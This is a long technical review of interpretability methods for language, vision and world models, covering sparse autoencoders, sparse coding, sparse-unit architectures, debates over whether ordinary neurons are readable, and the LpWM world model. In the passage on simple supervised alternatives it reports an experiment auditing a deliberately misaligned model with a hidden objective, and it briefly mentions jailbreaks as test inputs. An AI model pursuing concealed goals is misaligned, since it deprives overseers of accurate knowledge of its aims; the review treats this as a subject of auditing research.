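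Gao and colleagues also looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. The best latents did substantially better than the best single entries of the original activation vector. This comparison favours the SAE, though, because an SAE on GPT-2 small may have 32,768 latents, while the activation vector has only 768 entries.

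Pach and colleagues removed this advantage by including SAEs with as many latents as CLIP's layer has units. They scored each unit and latent by the average similarity of image pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it. They measured similarity using DINOv2, a separate image model. About 90% of the latents in a same-width SAE scored higher than the original units. The best original unit scored 0.01, and the best latent in each same-width SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE.

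To test whether the score matched human judgement, 71 participants compared pairs of image grids across 1,000 questions. Each grid contained the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, and participants chose the grid that looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time, ranging from 56% for pairs of units with nearly equal scores to 94% for pairs with the largest difference.

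The score is less suited to comparing sparse with dense units. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A sparse latent is at 0 for most images, so only a few pairs of images count toward its score. A dense unit has a middling value for most images, so its score averages over nearly all pairs, most of which have nothing in common. Some of the gap between 0.01 and 0.57 therefore comes from density itself. It would have been fairer to have people compare the images that most strongly activate the original units with those that most strongly activate the latents, without telling them which were which.

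The team also intervened on latents. They inserted an SAE into LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder, and asked for a love poem while showing it a white image. As they raised a latent associated with pencils, the poem shifted towards pencils until it was only about them. In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word while raising each of 1,000 latents in turn. The similarity between the word and the images that most strongly activate the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet pictures scored 0.185 with random class names and 0.283 with the correct ones.

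Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with CLIP's original neurons in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. In both groups, 10–15% of units could steer CLIP's output. The SAE had many more features, and so thousands more steerable ones. This makes it easier to find a unit that steers a given concept, but it isn't evidence that a typical sparse feature is easier to steer with than a typical neuron. Suppressing selected SAE features also improved CLIP on three tasks, including resistance to misleading text written on objects.

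### Sparse coding without an autoencoder

An SAE chooses all its active latents in one pass, which can produce a poor reconstruction when their directions overlap. In the worked example with $K=2$, the encoder would keep latents 2 and 3, with scores of 2.30 and 2.98. Both directions point mostly upwards, so the decoder would add the upward part twice, and the squared error would rise from 0.02 to 5.7. Training can adjust the encoder to reduce this double counting.

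Matching pursuit, an older method, selects latents one at a time. It picks latent 3, subtracts its contribution, and compares the directions again with what remains, $(0.11,\,-0.08)$. Its second choice is now latent 1, with a value of 0.11, and the error falls to 0.007. The K-SVD algorithm alternates between this kind of encoding and improving the dictionary. To improve a direction, it takes the inputs that use it, subtracts the other directions' contributions, and finds the single direction that best accounts for the rest.

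K-SVD used to be too slow for the activations of large models. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (Valentin et al., 2025) sped it up and applied it to CLIP's representations of captioned photographs. The faster K-SVD recovered about two-thirds of the original signal, compared with one-sixth for a sparse autoencoder. Its concept descriptions were also more diverse and more specific, on measures introduced in the paper.

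The method did not repeat its large advantage over the SAE in a broader comparison. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two language models, with six measures from the benchmark SAEBench, and on two versions of DINOv2. The results were competitive with those of established SAEs, and the paper concluded that SAEs do find strong solutions. The SAE's weakness on CLIP may therefore have been particular to that baseline, rather than a sign that SAEs are a poor way to find sparse codes.

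The same paper explains why neither method is sure to find the true features. The relevant quantity is the coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. Even when the dictionary is known, standard methods are guaranteed to recover the right code only if the number of active features $k$ satisfies

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, a dictionary much larger than $d$ has a coherence of at least about $1/\sqrt d$. For Gemma-2-2B, with $d=2{,}304$, that is $1/48$, so the recovery guarantee covers at most 24 active features. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on that model with 80 to 320 active latents. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, recovery may still succeed beyond the limit, though theorems of this kind do not guarantee it.

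### Random networks and random directions

Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained weights, random weights with the same mean and variance, and the weights from before training. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model fresh noise for every token. For 100 latents from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation and then judged which highlighted tokens actually activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Only the noise control scored close to chance.

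A random network doesn't destroy the structure of its input, and text is already sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is absent from almost every sentence, and a latent that fires only on that word is easy to describe. Its high score is accurate but doesn't measure what the network has learned.

The average score hides some differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while latents from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower explanation scores than the trained ones. The paper also cites work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from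 random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the input the way words are.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested whether SAEs can find features that are known to exist. They generated vectors with 100 entries, each a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

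When some features were much more common than others, which is more realistic, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. The top-K SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The uniqueness theorems for sparse codes assume an exact or nearly exact fit, and these results show that an SAE with a merely good fit can miss most of the features.

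On real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values, the second kept the encoder fixed at its random start, and the third let the decoder's directions move only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The third version nearly matched the ordinary SAE, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85% and getting an explanation score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. The team also tested editing, for example by transferring latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. On this test, the third version scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72.

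How damaging this is depends on how random the third version was. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length, and the encoder could learn without restriction. With fully random directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning evidently helps. But under the 0.8 threshold from the synthetic test, a direction that has turned by less than 37 degrees would still count as its random starting direction. If ordinary SAEs barely outperform such directions, their good scores can't show that they have found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs.

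Better measures do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs that people had labelled for attributes such as breast pattern. They matched each attribute to the latents that were active on photographs with that attribute. They then used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. The score on this second test fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, while the similarity score that Pach and colleagues had validated with people barely changed.

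Editing the photograph is a stronger test than captioning because it rules out many accidental correlations. But it changes the input rather than the latent code, so it shows what a latent responds to, not how the model uses it. As Klotz and colleagues enlarged the top-K SAE's dictionary on the bird data, the latents matched the labels increasingly well, but their responses to the edits became much worse. With more latents to choose from, more of them fit the labels by coincidence.

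### Simple supervised alternatives

If someone already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe trained on labelled examples may be enough. Klotz and colleagues trained one probe per attribute on the original image representations. These probes matched the labels much better than any SAE they tried, even when up to three SAE latents could stand for one attribute. Individual latents captured only part of the attribute information present in the representations.

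Korznikov and colleagues list similarly disappointing results for SAEs in language models. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who studied SAEs as a basis for probing, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. They cite Wu and colleagues (2025) and Smith and colleagues (2025) as evidence that SAEs perform weakly in applications.

A probe requires knowing the concept in advance, while an SAE may reveal one that nobody thought to label. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, within limits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which automated investigators had to discover the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. They succeeded with an SAE trained on the data that had produced the objective, but failed with one trained on a corpus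 that lacked the key documents. So an SAE can reveal an unexpected concept, but perhaps only if the concept is common enough in the SAE's training data.

### Latents that split, absorb and change between runs

An interpretable latent may also cover less than its label suggests. In feature splitting, several latents each represent part of one concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which one latent may represent as stripes and another as a belly. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive in some cases where a more specific latent is active. A "bird" latent, for example, might be active for every bird except parrots because a separate "parrot" latent is active for those.

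Absorption is a consequence of rewarding sparsity. Suppose the model represents a parrot as the sum of a bird direction and a parrot direction, perpendicular to each other and each with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two active latents, whose activations sum to 2. If the parrot latent instead points along the sum of both directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone, with an activation of 1.41. This scores better whether the SAE penalises the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. A sparsity objective favours this merger whenever one concept implies another, and someone who uses the bird latent to detect birds will miss the parrots.

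Larger dictionaries leave more room for specific latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that absorption may have made the larger of two dictionaries for the language model Qwen3-1.7B more fragmented. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages consistency across samples, and reports less splitting and absorption than in other SAEs that reconstruct about as well. Its comparison excludes Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries but reconstruct less accurately. These methods reduce splitting and absorption but don't remove the incentive for them.

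Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises the evidence. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random seed led to substantially different features, but Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the features are similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues reconciled the two findings by showing that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. This suggests that different SAEs find the same subspace but divide it along different axes, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale. Latents may be more consistent for image models. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, describe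 a small, stable dictionary of concepts in four models that combine images with text.

Instability matters most to researchers who want to treat an SAE's latents as the model's real variables. If training with another seed would have produced different latents, the label on any one of them describes the SAE at least as much as the model. Latents that recur across seeds are safer to interpret, though recurrence alone doesn't show that the model uses them.

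### Descriptions without sparsity

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which make activations readable by replacing the sparse code with a paragraph of English. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate. Because this reward doesn't require readable text, the team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and penalised large departures from that style. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

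The descriptions can guide interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to match about half the time. Descriptions also often contain false claims, such as quotations that do not appear in the input. Claims about general themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable.

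Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text can still misdescribe what the activation does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some support for this objection. They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with tasks such as determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. All their measures improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving, so text that is better for reconstruction is not always more useful to a person.

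Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the native language of an essay's writer when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay itself. But the verbaliser, the model that writes these descriptions, starts as a copy of the model under study. Because a world model such as LeWM cannot write text, applying the method to it would require a separate language model that first learns to interpret the world model's codes.

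### What changes when the predictor uses the sparse code

An SAE leaves the original model unchanged, so researchers can study a finished model without harming its performance. However, the SAE's reconstruction may omit information that the model needs. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Someone reading the latents therefore sees only enough of GPT-4's state to support a much weaker model. SAEs trained on finished video, weather and robot models may also omit information that those models need.

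A sparse world model such as LpWM has no such remainder, because its predictor receives the sparse code itself and can't use anything the code omits. If the model also carries a dense memory from step to step, however, information can bypass the sparse code. The units the predictor uses may still be hard to interpret, since it can combine many of them, just as a probe can.

Absorption could occur in a world model too. If the cube always lies on the table, contact between gripper and cube implies that the gripper is low. A sparsity objective then favours using one unit to represent both facts during contact, so the "gripper low" unit may be inactive when the robot is about to grasp. The SAEs in the synthetic test also learned mainly the most frequent features, so an SAE trained on a world model might miss a dropped cube, which may be rare in the recordings but important to anyone checking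 the robot's plan.

The argument from superposition is weaker for LeWM than for language models. A language model has to represent far more concepts than its vectors have entries, but LeWM's code has 192 entries for a scene with one arm and one cube, which is probably enough for every factor a person would name. If so, the main obstacle is rotation, meaning that the factors don't line up with individual entries, and a longer code does not solve that. Sparsity also suits text better, because most words are rare, while the gripper has a height in every frame. Success in language models is therefore only indirect evidence about world models. Networks whose own units are sparse provide closer evidence.

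## Language and vision models whose own units are sparse

### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make a language model's neurons easier to read by changing one function. A neuron here is a unit in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, one of the two kinds of layer that make up the model (the other is attention). The model computes a score for each neuron and passes the scores through an activation function. The team replaced the usual function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

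$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

A neuron whose score is well above the rest keeps most of that score, while the other scores shrink towards zero. For example, scores of (4, 1, 1, 1) become (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04).

The team showed raters the texts that most strongly activated each neuron, without telling them whether the neuron came from a SoLU model or an ordinary one. The raters quickly formed a clear hypothesis about what the neuron responded to for about 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones, but only after the team added layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation.

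That extra step also made the team worry that some features had become hidden. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks it to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalisation restores it to (1, −1, 1, −1). If another feature adds 4 to the first neuron's input, the same two steps give (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58), and the spread-out pattern almost vanishes. So a feature without its own neuron can still get through when no neuron is strongly active. The raters would have missed such features because they saw only each neuron's strongest activations.

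An October 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still listed sparse activations as one way to avoid superposition, but it focused on dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs.

### Codes that are either on or off

Weak activations can't carry hidden information if every unit is either fully on or fully off. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, imposed this on parts of a transformer by giving each part a codebook, a library of learned vectors called codes. The model compares an activation vector $a$ with every code and replaces it with the sum of the $k$ most similar ones:

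$$a\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{i\in S}c_i,$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to $a$. The team inserted these bottlenecks into trained models and fine-tuned them.

Their first test used data with known factors, generated by random walks through a machine with 100 states, each written as two digits. They trained a small transformer to predict the next digit, with each MLP layer passing on one code at a time. Many codes were each active for a single state. When such a code was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons when their thresholds were set to catch the same share of cases. Swapping in the codes for a different state moved the model's predictions almost entirely to those for the new state, so the codes influenced the predictions as well as matching the states.

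However, the model restricted to one active code generated fewer legal transitions. Only 64% of its transitions were legal moves of the machine, compared with 97% for the model without codebooks. Allowing 128 active codes raised the figure to 96%, but the team analysed the codes of the model with one active code.

In a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, the team allowed eight codes per attention head. The loss, which measures prediction error, rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Activating the football codes steered the model's output, raising the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. Codes also detected simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. But the team picked codes that looked interpretable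 and then searched for neurons to match them, so this comparison is weak evidence about a typical code. According to a summary published by the Stanford AI Lab, many codes in the larger model looked uninterpretable at a glance. Because this model had codebooks only on its attention heads, its MLP blocks could still pass on dense information.

### Image models with rectified codes

Contrastive learning trains an image encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops, and dissimilar codes to different photographs. The usual measure of similarity is the inner product, which doesn't change when all codes rotate together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that the standard method therefore has the rotation problem. They address it by setting the encoder's negative outputs to zero.

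Two non-negative codes have an inner product of zero only if no entry is active in both. Pushing the codes of different photographs apart therefore forces many entries to zero, and about 90% of the entries were zero for a typical photograph. Non-negativity also rules out most rotations of the codes. If one photograph has the code (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), any rotation that does more than swap the axes makes some entry negative.

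Wang and colleagues prove that this can identify the true factors when the factors are categories. They assume that each photograph belongs to one or a few hidden classes, and that the two altered versions are independent draws from the same class. An ideal code then has one entry per class,

$$\phi_c(x)=\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}},$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that photograph $x$ belongs to class $c$. The solution is unique, up to the order of the entries, if every class has at least one photograph that belongs to no other class. A cube's presence in the gripper could be such a class. The gripper's height could not, unless one divided it into intervals, which would give a place code.

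The experiments compared the sparse model with a dense one that had the same encoder and training but no rectification. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a linear classifier reached 69.4% accuracy with the sparse model and 68.7% with the dense one, so sparsity did not reduce accuracy here. The team also measured how often the images that activate a unit belong to a single class, and the sparse units were more consistent. This measure may favour sparse units, though. A dense unit is nonzero for nearly every image, so if any nonzero value counts as activation, the images that activate it come from all classes, even if its largest values occur mostly for one class.

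A second measure, SEPIN, estimates how much information about the image a unit carries that the other units lack. For the top 100 units, the sparse model scored 3.87 and the dense model 0.69, but over all units the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. The sparse model therefore has some unusually distinct units, but its average unit is about as distinct as the dense model's. Many of the sparse model's units activate for only a few images, which may explain the low average.

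*Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) applied rectification to a JEPA for images, using the regulariser that LpWM later adopted. This regulariser pushes each entry of the code towards a Gaussian or Laplace distribution with negative values replaced by zero, whereas LeJEPA pushes codes towards an ordinary Gaussian. Lowering the centre $\mu$ of the original distribution produces more zeros. The expected fraction of nonzero entries is the probability that the variable is positive before rectification. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

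The table gives results on ImageNet-100. The third column is a linear classifier's accuracy on the code, and the fourth is its accuracy on the layer below, which the constraint does not directly affect.

| Model | Active fraction | Accuracy, code | Accuracy, layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA (dense) | 1.00 | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Rectified LpJEPA, Laplace, $\mu=0$ | 0.69 | 80.4% | 84.7% |
| Rectified LpJEPA, Laplace, $\mu=-3$ | 0.01 | 71.9% | 82.7% |
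| Non-negative contrastive learning | 0.01 | 76.9% | 82.6% |

Moderate sparsity did not reduce accuracy, and in a wider sweep accuracy dropped sharply only when more than about 95% of entries were zero. These are single training runs, so differences of a point or less mean little. For every model, the layer below the sparse code gave better accuracy, so someone who only wanted to classify images would use that layer instead. However, a world model's predictor must use the sparse code if that is its only input.

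*Rectified LpJEPA* calls sparse, non-negative codes interpretable in its introduction, citing earlier work, but does not measure interpretability. It measures accuracy, sparsity, entropy and the statistical dependence between a code's entries. The entries were less dependent than in VICReg, a dense method that only removes correlations. However, independent entries can still mix factors. For example, independent Gaussian factors with equal variance remain independent after a rotation, even though each entry can then combine several factors.

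In one of the paper's few visual examples, the sparsest model searched for images similar to a photograph of a cat lying on a laptop and retrieved almost only laptops. After the team cropped the photograph to the cat, the model retrieved cats. The original code had evidently kept information about the cat but gave more weight to the laptop. Since retrieval compares whole codes, the example doesn't show what a single entry means.

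The study of a third image model includes both a dense baseline and a measure of legibility, but does not combine them. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP with rectified outputs and made the code 72 times longer, giving it 55,296 entries, of which under 1% were active. In small-scale tests, rectification alone reduced accuracy, while the longer code alone stayed dense and brought no improvement. Directly penalising activations or keeping only the top 512 worked worse than rectification. Qin and colleagues suggest that those methods impose sparsity too early, before the model has learned much.

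In the full-scale comparison, the sparse model averaged 75.6% on six image classification benchmarks, and the dense baseline averaged 75.1%. The sparse model was worse at matching images with captions, ranking the right image first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the dense baseline. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of an image, whereas captions often mention several.

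The paper measures a unit's legibility by its Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the unit, as measured with OpenAI's original CLIP. On ImageNet, the sparser of two Sparse CLIP models scored 0.559, two SAEs trained on existing CLIP models scored about 0.52, and the baseline for the whole dataset was 0.485. This is evidence for building sparsity into the model rather than adding an SAE afterwards, although the models also differed in size and training data. The paper gives no Clarity score for its dense CLIP, and such a score would be hard to interpret because any unit that is active for most images would score near the baseline.

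### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

All these models constrain activations, but a network can also have sparse weights. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if most of the weights are zero, it receives signals from only a few other units. Such a neuron may still be active for every input to the network, and one that is rarely active may have thousands of connections.

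Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also mildly constrained the activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

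To measure legibility, the team wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and the connections between them, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation, and counted its connections. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Disabling only the circuit's units severely impaired performance, so the model needed these circuits to do the tasks well.

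The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the string must close.

A second circuit keeps track of nested lists. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the preceding text, and stores the result in one unit whose magnitude represents the nesting depth. From this description, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about inputs that nobody had tried is closer to practical use than any result from the image models above.

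The depth unit matters for world models because depth is a graded quantity, like the gripper's height, and an activity penalty does not help separate such quantities from other factors. A weight constraint could in principle favour a "height" unit that is active in every frame, as long as few other units need it as an input. The constraint also favours some axes over others, since rotating a layer generally makes the sparse weight matrices next to it dense. No theorem guarantees that the favoured axes will match factors a person would name.

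These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the scale of leading language models. World models such as LeWM are much smaller, so researchers might have enough compute to train them even if sparsity required many times more.

The evidence for interpretability is also narrower than the 16-fold figure suggests. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, tested whether people can explain single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed, far more than in dense controls. The controls included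 a dense model paired with a sparse one trained on the same simple stories.

### Ordinary neurons may already be readable

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire now argue that language models never needed such constraints. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as a single job. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

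These numbers are much higher than earlier ones. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also retrained InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. He kept its size and training data the same but added other researchers' architectural improvements for helping deep networks learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If this holds up, poor training can make neurons unreadable, and a sparsity constraint isn't the only remedy.

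*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, tests the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero in each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The model needs few of these neurons at a time, but a neuron that is weak on one token can be strong on the next. The experiment therefore removed activations rather than neurons, although it is often described as pruning 92% of the neurons.

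The study also tested written descriptions of neurons. A language model given a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE latents, this test is easy because random text contains few near misses. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model in place of a disabled neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

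Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics, but its effect is the same in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that ordinary neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

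### The replies to Goodfire

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 language models must keep per token to prevent their loss from rising more than 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had left their model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

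In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear description, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction. This may reconcile Goodfire's results with OpenAI's 16-fold difference, since dense models could have readable neurons and still use too many of them in each task for a person to follow.

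Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), questions the texts on which Goodfire based its conclusions. It argues that researchers want to interpret models to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so they should test descriptions on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and randomly generated patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The post reports no experiments, so we don't know whether the descriptions would fail on these inputs. The argument applies equally to sparse models, where a unit that tracks contact in recordings of successful grasps may do something else when the cube slips.

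### Consequences for sparsity constraints

If Goodfire is right, finding readable units in a sparse language model would not be enough to justify a sparsity constraint, because a dense model might have them too. Researchers would have to compare the sparse model with a dense one whose neurons were described using the best current methods, and much of the older evidence, including the SoLU ratings and the codebook comparison, predates those methods. A constraint could still be worthwhile if it reduces the number of units a person has to read.

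Exact zeros also matter less on this view, because most of a neuron's activations can be nonzero and yet have so little effect that removing them hardly changes the output. A code with an active fraction of 1.0 might therefore be sparse in practice. Zeroing its smallest entries would test this.

LeWM's code would probably fail that check. Its training pushes the code toward independent Gaussian entries. In such a code, the 15 of 192 entries (7.8%) that are largest in magnitude account for only about 38% of the average squared length, so zeroing the others would remove most of that squared length.

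Goodfire studied neurons in hidden layers, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating such a layer changes what the network computes, so training can favour particular axes even without a sparsity constraint. But rotating LeWM's latent code does not change its training objective. Readable neurons in language models are therefore weak evidence that the entries of a dense latent code are readable, and a sparsity constraint on that code may still help. The hidden neurons inside LeWM's encoder and predictor are more like the ones Goodfire studied, so a researcher who claims that a sparse world model is easier to interpret should compare its code with those neurons as well as with the dense code.

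## World models trained with continuous sparse codes

Like LeWM, the sparse world model LpWM (Kuang and colleagues) consists of an encoder and a predictor. The main difference is that training pushes LpWM's codes towards a distribution that contains exact zeros.

### How LpWM produces exact zeros

The encoder and the predictor both end with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

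$$\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|_2+\lambda\,\mathcal R(z_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, prevents collapse by comparing the codes with random samples from the target distribution.

The program produces each entry of a target sample by drawing a number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and setting it to zero if it is negative. By default, the distribution has centre $\mu = 0$ and scale $\sigma = \sqrt{1/2}$, which gives it a variance of one. Half of the draws are then negative, so a code that matched the target perfectly would have an active fraction of 0.5. If the centre is below zero, the expected fraction falls to $\tfrac12 e^{\mu/\sigma}$, about 0.12 for $\mu=-1$ and 0.03 for $\mu=-2$.

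The program compares the two distributions along one random direction at a time, as LeWM does, because comparing them over hundreds of entries at once would take far too many samples.

1. Draw a random direction.
2. Project a batch of codes and an equal number of target samples onto it, which turns each of them into a single number.
3. Sort the two lists of numbers.
4. Average the squared differences between numbers of the same rank.

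Suppose three codes project to 0.2, 1.1 and 0.5, and three target samples project to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. The sorted lists are (0.2, 0.5, 1.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.9). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and the penalty for this direction is their mean, 0.02. The full penalty $\mathcal R$ averages over 1,024 directions in some experiments and 8,192 in others.

LeWM does not need target samples, because a standard Gaussian has the same bell-shaped projection in every direction. The projection of a rectified distribution varies with direction, as Kuang and colleagues explained in their earlier work on still images. For the same reason, rotating a code generally changes its penalty in LpWM but not in LeWM. LpWM's training therefore favours some axes over others, which would be necessary for units to match single factors, although the favoured axes may still mix the factors.

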